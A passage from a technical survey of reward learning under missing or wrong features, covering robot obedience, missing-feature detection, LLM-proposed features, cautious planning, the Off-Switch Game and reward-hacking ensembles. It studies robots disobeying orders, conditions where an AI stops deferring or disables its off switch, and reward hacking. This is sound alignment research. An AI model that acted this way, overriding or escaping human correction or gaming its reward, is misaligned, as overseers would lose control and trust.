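The orders follow the Boltzmann model with a rationality parameter of 1/2, so the person often makes mistakes. (The paper uses the inverse of this parameter and sets it to 2.) Rounds are independent, so the robot's actions never affect its later options. Milli and colleagues measure obedience, which is the probability that the robot carries out the order, and the autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward the robot can expect than if it always obeyed.

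"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that when the robot has the right features, the best policy is to act on the posterior mean of the weights. On average, this policy does at least as well as blind obedience, and it does better whenever the person is imperfect. To do better, the robot has to disobey sometimes. As it learns the weights, it recognises more of the person's mistakes, so its obedience falls until it follows an order only when the order is the best action. When the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually improve more on blind obedience, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

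Milli and colleagues then gave the wrong number of features to a robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the past orders most probable. A robot with surplus features obeyed more than one with the correct list, and its advantage over blind obedience still converged to the maximum. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. With fewer features, the robot has fewer ways to explain an order, so it dismisses more good orders as mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are far better than too few.

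By a rough calculation, the robot in this game must be missing about half the features before following every order earns more reward than acting on what it has learned. Once the robot has learned the weights of the features it knows, it picks the action that scores best on those, and the unknown features add nothing on average. Its expected reward per round is then about 4.7 with all ten features, 4.5 with nine, 3.3 with five and 2.9 with four. Following every order earns a little over 3.

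A missing feature does less harm in the game than it might elsewhere, because the game's features all tend to matter about equally and vary independently. Outside the game, one missing feature could be enough to make a robot perform badly. For example, a robot whose list leaves out people will do badly on a crowded pavement, however well it accounts for distance and hills.

### A test based on first orders

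Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice that features are missing. It relies on how a maximum-likelihood robot treats its first order. If some weights make the ordered action the best one, scaling them up brings the probability of the order closer to 1. The best-fitting weights would therefore be infinite, as with eight detours out of eight, so they cap the size of the weights. With a high enough cap, the robot obeys its first order whenever any weights would make that action the best.

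Some orders fail this condition. Suppose length is the only feature on the list, and the robot can take routes of 10, 12 or 15 metres. The person orders the 12-metre route because it is the shortest one that avoids the flowers. Someone who dislikes distance would order the 10-metre route and someone who likes it would order the 15-metre one, so no weight on length makes the 12-metre route the best choice, and the robot refuses the order.

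In the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been its first order. If the share it would have obeyed is clearly below 1, the robot concludes that its list of features is probably wrong and keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary one when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

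The test can miss small gaps. When ten actions have nine randomly drawn features, each action is the best under some weights, so a robot that lacks one feature out of ten always passes. This does little harm in this game, where nine features are nearly as good as ten, but it would matter if the missing feature were important.

The test also depends on the robot using maximum likelihood. A robot that acts on its posterior mean may refuse a first order because of its prior, so a refusal doesn't show that a feature is missing. Milli and colleagues count this in favour of maximum likelihood, and add that a maximum-likelihood robot's actions stay the same if it is wrong about how rational the person is. The Bayesian methods in earlier sections all need a prior, so they share the problem with refusals. A Bayesian robot could avoid it by checking separately whether any weights would make the order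 the best option, while still acting on its posterior mean.

### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

In the 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm further from their body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it has one for distance to the table, and the push also happens to bring the cup closer to the table. An ordinary learner therefore infers that the person wants the cup lower.

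Their method asks whether the push was an efficient way to change the listed features. Let u be the actual push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The estimated rationality parameter is

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ says how much people mind effort. (The 2018 version has no λ, which is the same as setting it to 1.)

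In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1 and height as the only listed feature, a person pushes down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 3, so the squared effort is 10. Pushing straight down would have lowered the cup just as much with a squared effort of 1, so β is 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. If the sideways force had been only 0.2, β would have been 25. A low β suggests that the person was trying to change something other than height.

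The robot then updates its weights by

new weights = old weights − α × p × (features after the push − features before)

Here α is a step size, and the minus sign appears because the paper's weights define a cost instead of a reward. The factor p is the probability that the listed features explain the push. Older methods set p to 1, so they learn from every push. The new method calculates p from the estimated β, using a relationship the researchers calibrated with pushes whose purpose they knew. When p is near zero, the robot hardly changes its weights.

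For this calibration, 12 people each deliberately corrected the arm by changing its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The researchers then analysed the recordings with different subsets of the features included in the robot's model. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the included ones, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the person did not intend to teach.

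A second study with 12 participants tested the full method while the robot was learning. In two tasks the cup was too high, and in the other two it was at the wrong angle. The robot knew the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When it didn't, the new method came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than the old one (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the robot did know the feature, the two methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991), so the new method's caution did little harm.

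Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids a mistake, but the feature is still missing from its list.

### A clumsy person or a missing feature?

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over 19 weight vectors, all scaled to the same length, and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If only low values of β are probable, whatever the weights, then no reward on the list explains the person's behavior well.

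The robot's list had three features: efficiency of movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. In each of four situations, 12 people guided the arm by hand while concentrating on one goal.

| Goal of the demonstrations | On the list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high β for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from one's body | No | Low β and no preferred weights |
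| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some people, high β and a preference for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The first two results are what the method should produce. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently but wrongly concluded that people were avoiding the laptop, a mistake like the one with sunshine and the flower bed. Other participants' paths passed near the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again.

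The fourth result shows the opposite error, in which the robot knew the relevant feature but still treated people's movements as noisy. The optimal demonstration lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually. Even in the laptop task, the most probable β fell from about 100 for a good single demonstration to about 1 for all 12 because two people passed too close to the laptop.

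A low β can therefore mean that the person is clumsy, that a feature is missing, or that the Boltzmann model poorly describes how people move. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. They also warn that a long feature list makes missing features harder to detect, because some listed feature will usually explain a single demonstration. This is a drawback of Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features.

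More varied data can help, because errors caused by a missing feature should form a pattern, while a clumsy person's errors should be scattered. In the sunshine example, the robot predicts that the person will choose the shade about 69% of the time at any hour. The person actually chooses it 88% of the time in the morning and 10% in the evening, and random slips are very unlikely to produce such a gap. β alone doesn't reveal the gap, and neither does the "none of these" option, because sunshine beats random choice by 35 to 1. An engineer should check whether the errors form a pattern, as well as how large they are overall.

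The right response to a detected problem depends on the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask for clarification when it is working with the person, and ignore the input when it is doing a routine job. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the person. These responses are compatible, because a robot can do what the person asks this time without inferring what they will want next time.

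### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. Reversible-jump methods such as BNP-FIRL can't do this when the feature isn't a combination of measurements they already have. One option is to ask the person to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a kind of lesson called a feature trace, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extended the method. If a correction produces a β below some threshold, the robot stops updating its weights and asks for traces. To teach "distance from the laptop", the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable.

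The person never has to give numbers. The method assumes only that the feature weakens along each trace, and that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. A trace with 31 recorded states then yields 465 comparisons of the form "the feature is stronger here than there", so ten traces yield 4,650. A neural network φ learns from them through the formula

P(feature is stronger in s than in s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(s′) − φ(s)))

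This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the feature in place of the reward. The robot adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the earlier correction that it couldn't explain.

An expert needed only about four traces to teach simple features, such as distance to the table or laptop. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects, took more traces and was still less accurate. In an online study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features by moving a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the correct ones than an untrained network was, and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.096).

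The researchers also tested whether a taught feature improves the learned reward. In each of three tasks, the robot knew one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, and an expert taught it the missing feature. The resulting rewards were closer to the true reward than those a neural network learned from demonstrations, even though the network could also use the known features and received more data.

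Feature traces also have a credit problem. When the network received both the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the robot's hand, it learned accidental correlations, so the researchers trained it on positions alone or on orientation alone. The method also assumes that the person knows which feature they were correcting. That is reasonable just after a deliberate push, but the robot asks for a trace only if its existing features explain the push poorly. If the laptop feature explains it well enough, β stays high and the robot doesn't ask for one.

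### Variables the agent has never measured

A learner also has to decide what to do with its old data when the list grows. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) studies an agent that starts out unaware of some variables and actions, including variables that affect the reward. The paper describes this problem as a kind of "reverse Bayesianism", a term from economics for beliefs over an expanding set of hypotheses.

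In their model, an expert watches the agent and gives advice only when it has been doing badly for a while, in the form "in the last step, it would have been better to do this than that". The expert doesn't describe the whole situation, because that could mean listing many variables that the agent doesn't represent. The agent can still learn that a variable is missing. If the expert's advice implies that going round is better in one situation and worse in another, and the agent can't distinguish the two, they must differ in some way that it doesn't yet represent.

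Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent eventually behaves almost optimally, whatever it was unaware of at the start. In their experiments, it learned faster when it kept what it already knew after each discovery instead of starting again. But the expert in this model knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake, and the agent sees its own rewards. A robot that has to infer the reward from a fallible person has neither advantage, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

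They also assume that the agent can't observe a variable until it becomes aware of it, so its old records don't contain the variable's values. In reward learning, too, it matters what the old records contain. If the robot kept video of the 80 walks, it can add the flower bed to its list and score the old walks again. Even if it gave "bed only" a thousandth of the prior probability of "sun only", "bed only" would end up about two million times as probable. If it recorded only whether each route was sunny, it has to collect new evidence about the bed. A designer who isn't sure of the feature list should therefore store the raw data.

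### Asking a language model what is missing

Teaching features by hand takes effort, so recent work asks language models to propose them. *Masked IRL* (2025) instead asks a model to choose from a list of five known features, and the October 2026 question-asking method by Merker and colleagues also starts from a given set of candidates.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that builds the list of features as the robot learns. The robot computes the best trajectory under its current reward and gives it to a language model together with the person's demonstration. The language model names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to compute it. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then fits the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's behaviour is close enough to the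 demonstration.

The table shows results for a simulated arm carrying coffee, after the researchers moved the objects. The best possible trajectory scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Two of the comparisons use a language model to suggest features without demonstrations, and one of those also uses the model to set the weights.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model suggests features | Model suggests features and weights | No features, raw state only |
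|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Showing the model what the robot got wrong helped a lot with the laptop, but not with distance to the person. The test was also easier than real use, because the program decided when to stop adding features by comparing trajectories using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could decide when to stop instead.

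*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives some support for having a language model name the features and then learning their weights from behaviour. In one experiment, a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It correctly picked forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but combined them so badly that the reward penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and gave the robot credit for not moving.

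If a method only adds features, the list accumulates irrelevant ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the list in response to typed corrections. When a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add a feature for distance to the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. FLEX then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

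In seven small navigation problems that each needed a different mix of edits, FLEX scored 0.91 when it only had to broaden a feature and at least 0.99 on the others. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but between 0.59 and 0.77 whenever a feature needed broadening. Another method started from an exhaustive list and had the language model delete whatever looked irrelevant. It scored between 0.43 and 1.00, so starting with a long list does not solve the problem if the pruning method is poor.

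Twelve people then corrected simulated robot arms through sequences of five changing scenes. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006), performing the task and avoiding unintended consequences. However, the participants were teaching preferences that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and could see the robot's goal trajectory on the screen. The paper acknowledges that the method works for common preferences and fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. All the FLEX and ALGAE experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may propose better features, but better general knowledge still won't reveal one person's unusual preferences.

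FLEX and ALGAE also make a yes-or-no decision about each proposed feature, without keeping a probability that it matters. FLEX deletes a feature if the language model calls it irrelevant. A spike-and-slab learner could instead give each proposed feature a modest prior probability of mattering and update it from the person's behaviour. Even with prior odds of 1 to 19 that the flower bed matters, the 80 walks in the sunshine example would make the robot practically certain that it does.

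Such proposals are limited to what the robot can measure, because the language model has to write code that computes the feature from recorded data. In the earlier example of the undetectable wasps' nest, the model might output the correct reason but be unable to turn it into a feature.

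## Does uncertainty over features make a learner cautious?

If two learners both maximise expected reward, one that gives an unfamiliar feature a 50% chance of mattering can behave exactly like one that has left the feature off its list, and so be no safer.

### How averaging removes the uncertainty

For each feature j, let Φⱼ(π) be the discounted total that a robot can expect to accumulate by following policy π. These totals depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on what the person wants. With a linear reward, the value of a policy is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. Averaging over the posterior gives

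E[value of π | D] = E[w₁ | D] × Φ₁(π) + … + E[wₖ | D] × Φₖ(π)

Only the posterior means of the weights appear in this quantity, so a robot that maximises it acts as if it knew that each weight equals its mean. This is the linear case of a result by Ramachandran and Amir. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a newer proof of that result.

Now suppose the delivery robot comes to a strip of wet cement, which was not on any of the walks it watched. Its list includes wet cement, with a probability p of mattering and a slab centred on zero. As with route length in the flower-bed example, the walks carry no information about the weight on cement, so its mean is still

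p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0

The robot drives through the cement if that shortens the trip by even a centimetre, whether p is 0.01 or 0.99 and whether the slab's width is 2 or 200.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that arguments of this kind assume the agent can't learn more about its reward. The cement example also assumes that the robot cares only about the average outcome, and that its prior gives good and bad effects equal probability. A designer can make the robot more cautious by changing any of these assumptions.

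### Lava that the designer forgot

A robot that plans for bad outcomes instead of the average outcome will treat an uncertain weight differently from a weight of zero. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combined this kind of planning with a new source of evidence about what people want, the reward function an engineer writes down.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function and checks it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered. Instead of taking her reward function literally, the robot treats it as evidence about her true weights:

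P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training)

The expected true reward is what a robot following the written weights would earn on the training maps. The rationality parameter β now measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on what a robot earns there. Alice's written reward is equally probable whether she hates lava or loves it, even if she wrote a weight of zero for it, so the posterior for lava equals the prior, as it did for wet cement.

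The inference takes a lot of computation because the probability has to sum to 1 over all the reward functions Alice could have written, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares her reward with a random sample of alternatives. The other works out how a robot with her reward would behave on the training maps, treats this behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

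To plan, the robot draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior and looks for the trajectory that does best under the worst vector in the set. It can pick one worst vector for the whole trajectory or a new one at each step. Picking a new one at each step worked much better in tests, probably because each vector then only has to assign a low reward to one type of terrain, not to all of them at once.

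Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot gains 0.5 reward by crossing some unknown ground instead of going round it, and the weight on the feature for that ground is either +1 or −1. If the feature equals 1 on the unknown ground and 0 elsewhere, the worst case is −0.5 for crossing and 0 for going round, so the robot goes round. If we subtract 1 from the feature everywhere, the worst case becomes 0.5 for crossing and −1 for going round, so the robot crosses. A robot that maximises expected reward would make the same choice before and after the subtraction. For worst-case planning, a feature value of zero therefore has to represent something familiar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero to the average feature values from training, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

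The method was tested on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a feature for lava. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched throughout training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot using the method reliably avoided the lava in both versions, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it.

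In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided the lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. When the designer had first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot had to infer the designer's weights from these wrong labels. The designers were simulated, so the results don't show how well the model describes the mistakes of real engineers.

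The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid as carefully as lava. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) raises the same objection, that an agent which avoids harmful new states also avoids beneficial ones.

A sparse prior causes the opposite problem. If lava has a 1% chance of mattering and is equally likely to be good or bad, a set of 50 sampled weight vectors has only a 22% chance of containing a negative weight on lava. Without a negative weight, the worst weight in the set is zero and the robot drives straight across the lava. With 1,000 samples, the chance rises to 99%. The robot's caution therefore depends on the number of samples, a computational setting unrelated to lava.

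### How much should uncertainty cost?

A less extreme approach is to subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns a reward model from people's comparisons and then trains a language model to score well on it. Their formula is

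cautious value = −κ × ln E[exp(−reward / κ)]

A larger κ makes the learner less cautious. The cautious value approaches the mean reward as κ grows, and the worst possible reward as κ approaches zero. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the cautious value is the mean minus variance/(2κ).

Suppose an action is worth 1 plus the effect of an unfamiliar feature. The feature matters with probability p, and if it does, its effect is equally likely to be +5 or −5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot acts if the action's value is positive. The table compares the rules on this example with κ = 1.

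| Probability p that the feature matters | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Full formula | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | −5.25 | −2.63 | −4 |
| 0.10 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.12 | −4 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 | −0.54 | −4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | −4 |

The robot always acts if it uses the mean and never acts if it uses the worst case. The variance penalty stops it when p is above 0.08, and the full formula does so when p is above about 0.023. At p = 0.5, the variance penalty gives a value of −5.25, which is lower than the value of the worst possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but they still recommend the variance version for small groups of reward models, because so few models can't support a more detailed estimate. The full formula is the better choice for a spike-and-slab posterior, because a large chance of no effect combined with a small chance of a big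 one is far from a normal distribution.

Both penalties shrink as p decreases, so a prior that makes every feature improbable makes the robot less cautious, even if the robot has no evidence that those features are harmless.

### Assuming that unfamiliar things are bad

A designer can also change the prior instead of the planning, so that unfamiliar features have a negative mean weight. One justification is that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes would make things worse. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a 2019 method that relies on this assumption and rewards an agent for keeping certain features as it found them.

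The assumption has to be very strong to have much effect on a sparse learner. Suppose the unfamiliar feature in the example is always harmful when it matters, with an effect of −5. The action is then worth 1 − 5p on average, so the robot still acts whenever p is below 0.2. At p = 0.05, the penalty would have to be larger than 20 to stop it. With a penalty that large, the robot avoids the pot of gold again, and the cause is harder to find because it is in the prior instead of the planner.

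Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applies pessimism to whole models of the world. The agent considers a set of models and picks the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them. A single parameter sets how many models it considers. Cohen proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designers can't say which events they are worried about. A pessimistic agent would learn little on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor act for it. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power, and the proof requires an assumption about the models it can consider.

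### Letting the person decide

Penalties and pessimistic priors both make the robot give up good outcomes to avoid bad ones. The robot can avoid this loss by asking the person, who can approve the pot of gold and reject the lava.

The Off-Switch Game is the standard model of deferral. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

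Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth

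0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the 40% of cases in which the booking would have cost Alice 20 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the gain can be tiny. If Rob thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

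People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a person who follows the Boltzmann model. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × P(overruled)

S is the average rate at which the person's probability of approving rises with U. It is high when the person's decisions track what is good for them. P(overruled) is the probability that the person rejects the option the robot would have chosen alone. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the robot's loss from being overruled at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what to do, and the toddler's decisions are close to random, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

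Later work extends the result beyond these simple assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

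In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When is a question worth asking?

In the Off-Switch Game, the robot is uncertain about a single number. If a robot is instead uncertain about which features affect the reward, its gain from asking depends on how likely it thinks each feature is to matter.

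Take the action worth 1 plus the effect of an unfamiliar feature again. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, whatever p is. If the robot asks a person who knows the answer, there are three possibilities:

| Effect of the feature | Probability | What the person says | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − p | Go ahead | 1 |
| +5 | p/2 | Go ahead | 6 |
| −5 | p/2 | Stop | 0 |

The average is (1 − p) + 3p, or 1 + 2p, so asking gains 2p. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 0.1, the robot should ask only when p is above 0.05.

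Because of that threshold, the choice of prior over structures affects safety: it determines whether the robot asks when it has no evidence about the unfamiliar feature. If the prior gives each feature an even chance of mattering, the robot gains 1 by asking, ten times the penalty for asking. With the beta-binomial prior on a list of 20 features, whether it asks depends on how many of the other 19 matter. If ten of them do, p is 0.52 and the robot asks. If none do, p is 0.048, the gain is 0.095, and the robot acts without asking. With an inclusion probability of 0.001, which would suit a list of 1,000 features, the gain is only 0.002, so the robot again acts without asking.

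This may be reasonable, because a robot that asks about every feature wastes a lot of time if very few of them matter. But people usually choose sparse priors to improve predictions or to keep a long list of features manageable, and they may not notice that this also determines when the robot asks for help.

A robot with a sparse prior should still ask in two cases. The first is when an action involves many unfamiliar features. If there are 20 of them, each with a 1% chance of mattering, the gain from asking about the action as a whole is about 0.37. A robot that considered the features one at a time would calculate a gain of 0.02 for each and never ask. The second is when the choice will come up again. If the robot expects to face it 100 times and can reuse the answer, the threshold for p falls from 0.05 to 0.0005.

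A stuck sampler can also stop the robot from asking, even if the prior is sensible. Suppose the flower bed and the sunshine coincided on every walk, so the correct posterior is split evenly between "bed only" and "sun only". The robot reaches a bed in the shade, and crossing it would save 1. The penalty for crossing is about 1.9 under "bed only" and zero under "sun only". Crossing is therefore worth 0.05 on average and asking is worth 0.5, so the robot should ask even though asking reduces its reward by 0.1. If the chain has spent its whole run at "sun only", the robot assigns almost no probability to the bed mattering, so it sees no benefit in asking and drives across. If the chain is stuck at "bed only", the robot goes round without asking. A slab that is too wide can have a similar effect.

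One safeguard is to base some of the robot's questions on what it has permission to change instead of on probability. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a 2018 method in which the agent has permission to change certain features and uses a separate criterion to decide when to ask its supervisor about changing others. A designer could go further and require the robot to ask before changing any feature it doesn't have permission to change. The robot would then ask about the wet cement however small p was, but it would probably ask far too often in a cluttered house.

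### Ways that deferral can fail

Neth argues that uncertainty about preferences doesn't guarantee deferral, for two separate reasons.

First, the robot may not value information. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to learn, because new evidence might mislead it. An agent that avoids situations where it can't assign precise probabilities may also prefer not to learn. Risk-averse planning can therefore undermine deferral, which is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the two.

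The requirement that the agent update by Bayes' theorem is also hard to meet. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and Neth notes that any nonzero chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which the agent should refuse information. Reward learners use samplers that only approximate the posterior, so they don't satisfy Good's conditions either. Neth shows only that such situations exist, so it is unclear how often this would matter in practice.

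The second reason is that the person's answer may be misleading. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or wrong about what she wants. A robot that is already more confident will stop deferring at a lower rate of human error. Suppose that Alice's answer is the opposite of the right one with probability ε. If Rob believes that the hotel's value lies between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and he books without asking once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. In the original example, where the value lies between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob keeps asking until the error rate reaches 31%.

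Good's theorem still holds for Rob here, because a robot that defers has to do what Alice says, not just learn from it. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose for itself, listening would never hurt, but at an error rate of 2% Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

With an unfamiliar feature, errors make a sparse prior more dangerous. If the person answers wrongly with probability ε, the gain from asking falls from 2p to

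2p − ε(1 + 4p)

At an error rate of 5%, the robot won't ask a question unless p is above 0.028, even if asking carries no penalty. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, this error rate raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.083.

One could reply that a robot shouldn't defer to someone who is probably wrong, and Milli and colleagues' robot earned more reward by sometimes disobeying. Neth accepts this if the robot's prior is reasonable. But designers make the robot uncertain because nobody can write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior may be just as hard. Neth's more alarming example, also from Russell, is a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If its prior makes it confident enough that people won't mind, it carries out the plan without asking.

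Neth's objections defeat the guarantee, but an uncertain robot still has an incentive to ask in many ordinary cases, and the 31% threshold shows that this incentive can remain despite a lot of human error. The incentive is weakest when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the robot to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

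### Measuring uncertainty without using it

Experiments with trained agents support the posterior-mean argument. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it receives without doing what its designers want. In a 6 × 6 grid, the agent earned 10 for reaching a goal and 4 for visiting a trap that the designers wanted it to avoid. It kept five separate estimates of each action's value and used their disagreement as one measure of uncertainty. The second measure was the disagreement among three simulated annotators who rated the rewards.

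The full method chose actions by the score

mean value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

where uncertainty is the average of the two measures and λ was 2. The table shows average visits to the trap late in training.

| Uncertainty measured | Did it reduce the score? | Trap visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 16.2 |
| Disagreement among value estimates | No | 14.8 |
| Both kinds | No | 13.5 |
| Disagreement among annotators | Yes | 9 |
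| Disagreement among value estimates | Yes | 4 |
| Both kinds | Yes | 0 |

Measuring both kinds of uncertainty without using them barely helped. The visits stopped only when the agent's objective included the uncertainty.

The experiment's design probably explains part of the effect's size. One simulated annotator gave much noisier ratings at the trap than anywhere else, so the uncertainty signal identified the place the agent was supposed to avoid. The cautious agent's average true return was −4.0, which is exactly the penalty for taking 40 steps without reaching the goal, so the agent may have avoided the trap without doing the task. Singha also reports that the agent became too cautious to explore properly when λ was above 10. The formula is also flawed because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so among actions with negative values, the agent would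 prefer the uncertain ones.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, provide cleaner evidence that using uncertainty reduces risk. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, but the models gave the same answer very different scores. In a simulated choice among three options, a policy that trusted noisy reward estimates had a 39% chance of doing worse than random choice. This fell to 0.15% when the policy moved less towards options with uncertain estimates. However, the cautious policy can get less reward when the estimates are accurate. The analysis also assumes that the errors average out to zero, which excludes the kind of error that a missing feature causes.

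### When every model makes the same mistake

A penalty for disagreement works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. In one of Singha's tests, an existing method using an ensemble, or group of models, repeatedly overestimated artificially inflated rewards. Singha attributes this to spurious agreement, meaning that the models had converged on the same false value.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already found this problem in ensembles of reward models for language models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but some kinds of hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

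Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose that each of J models makes an error with two independent parts: a shared part c, which is the same for every model, and a private part u. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

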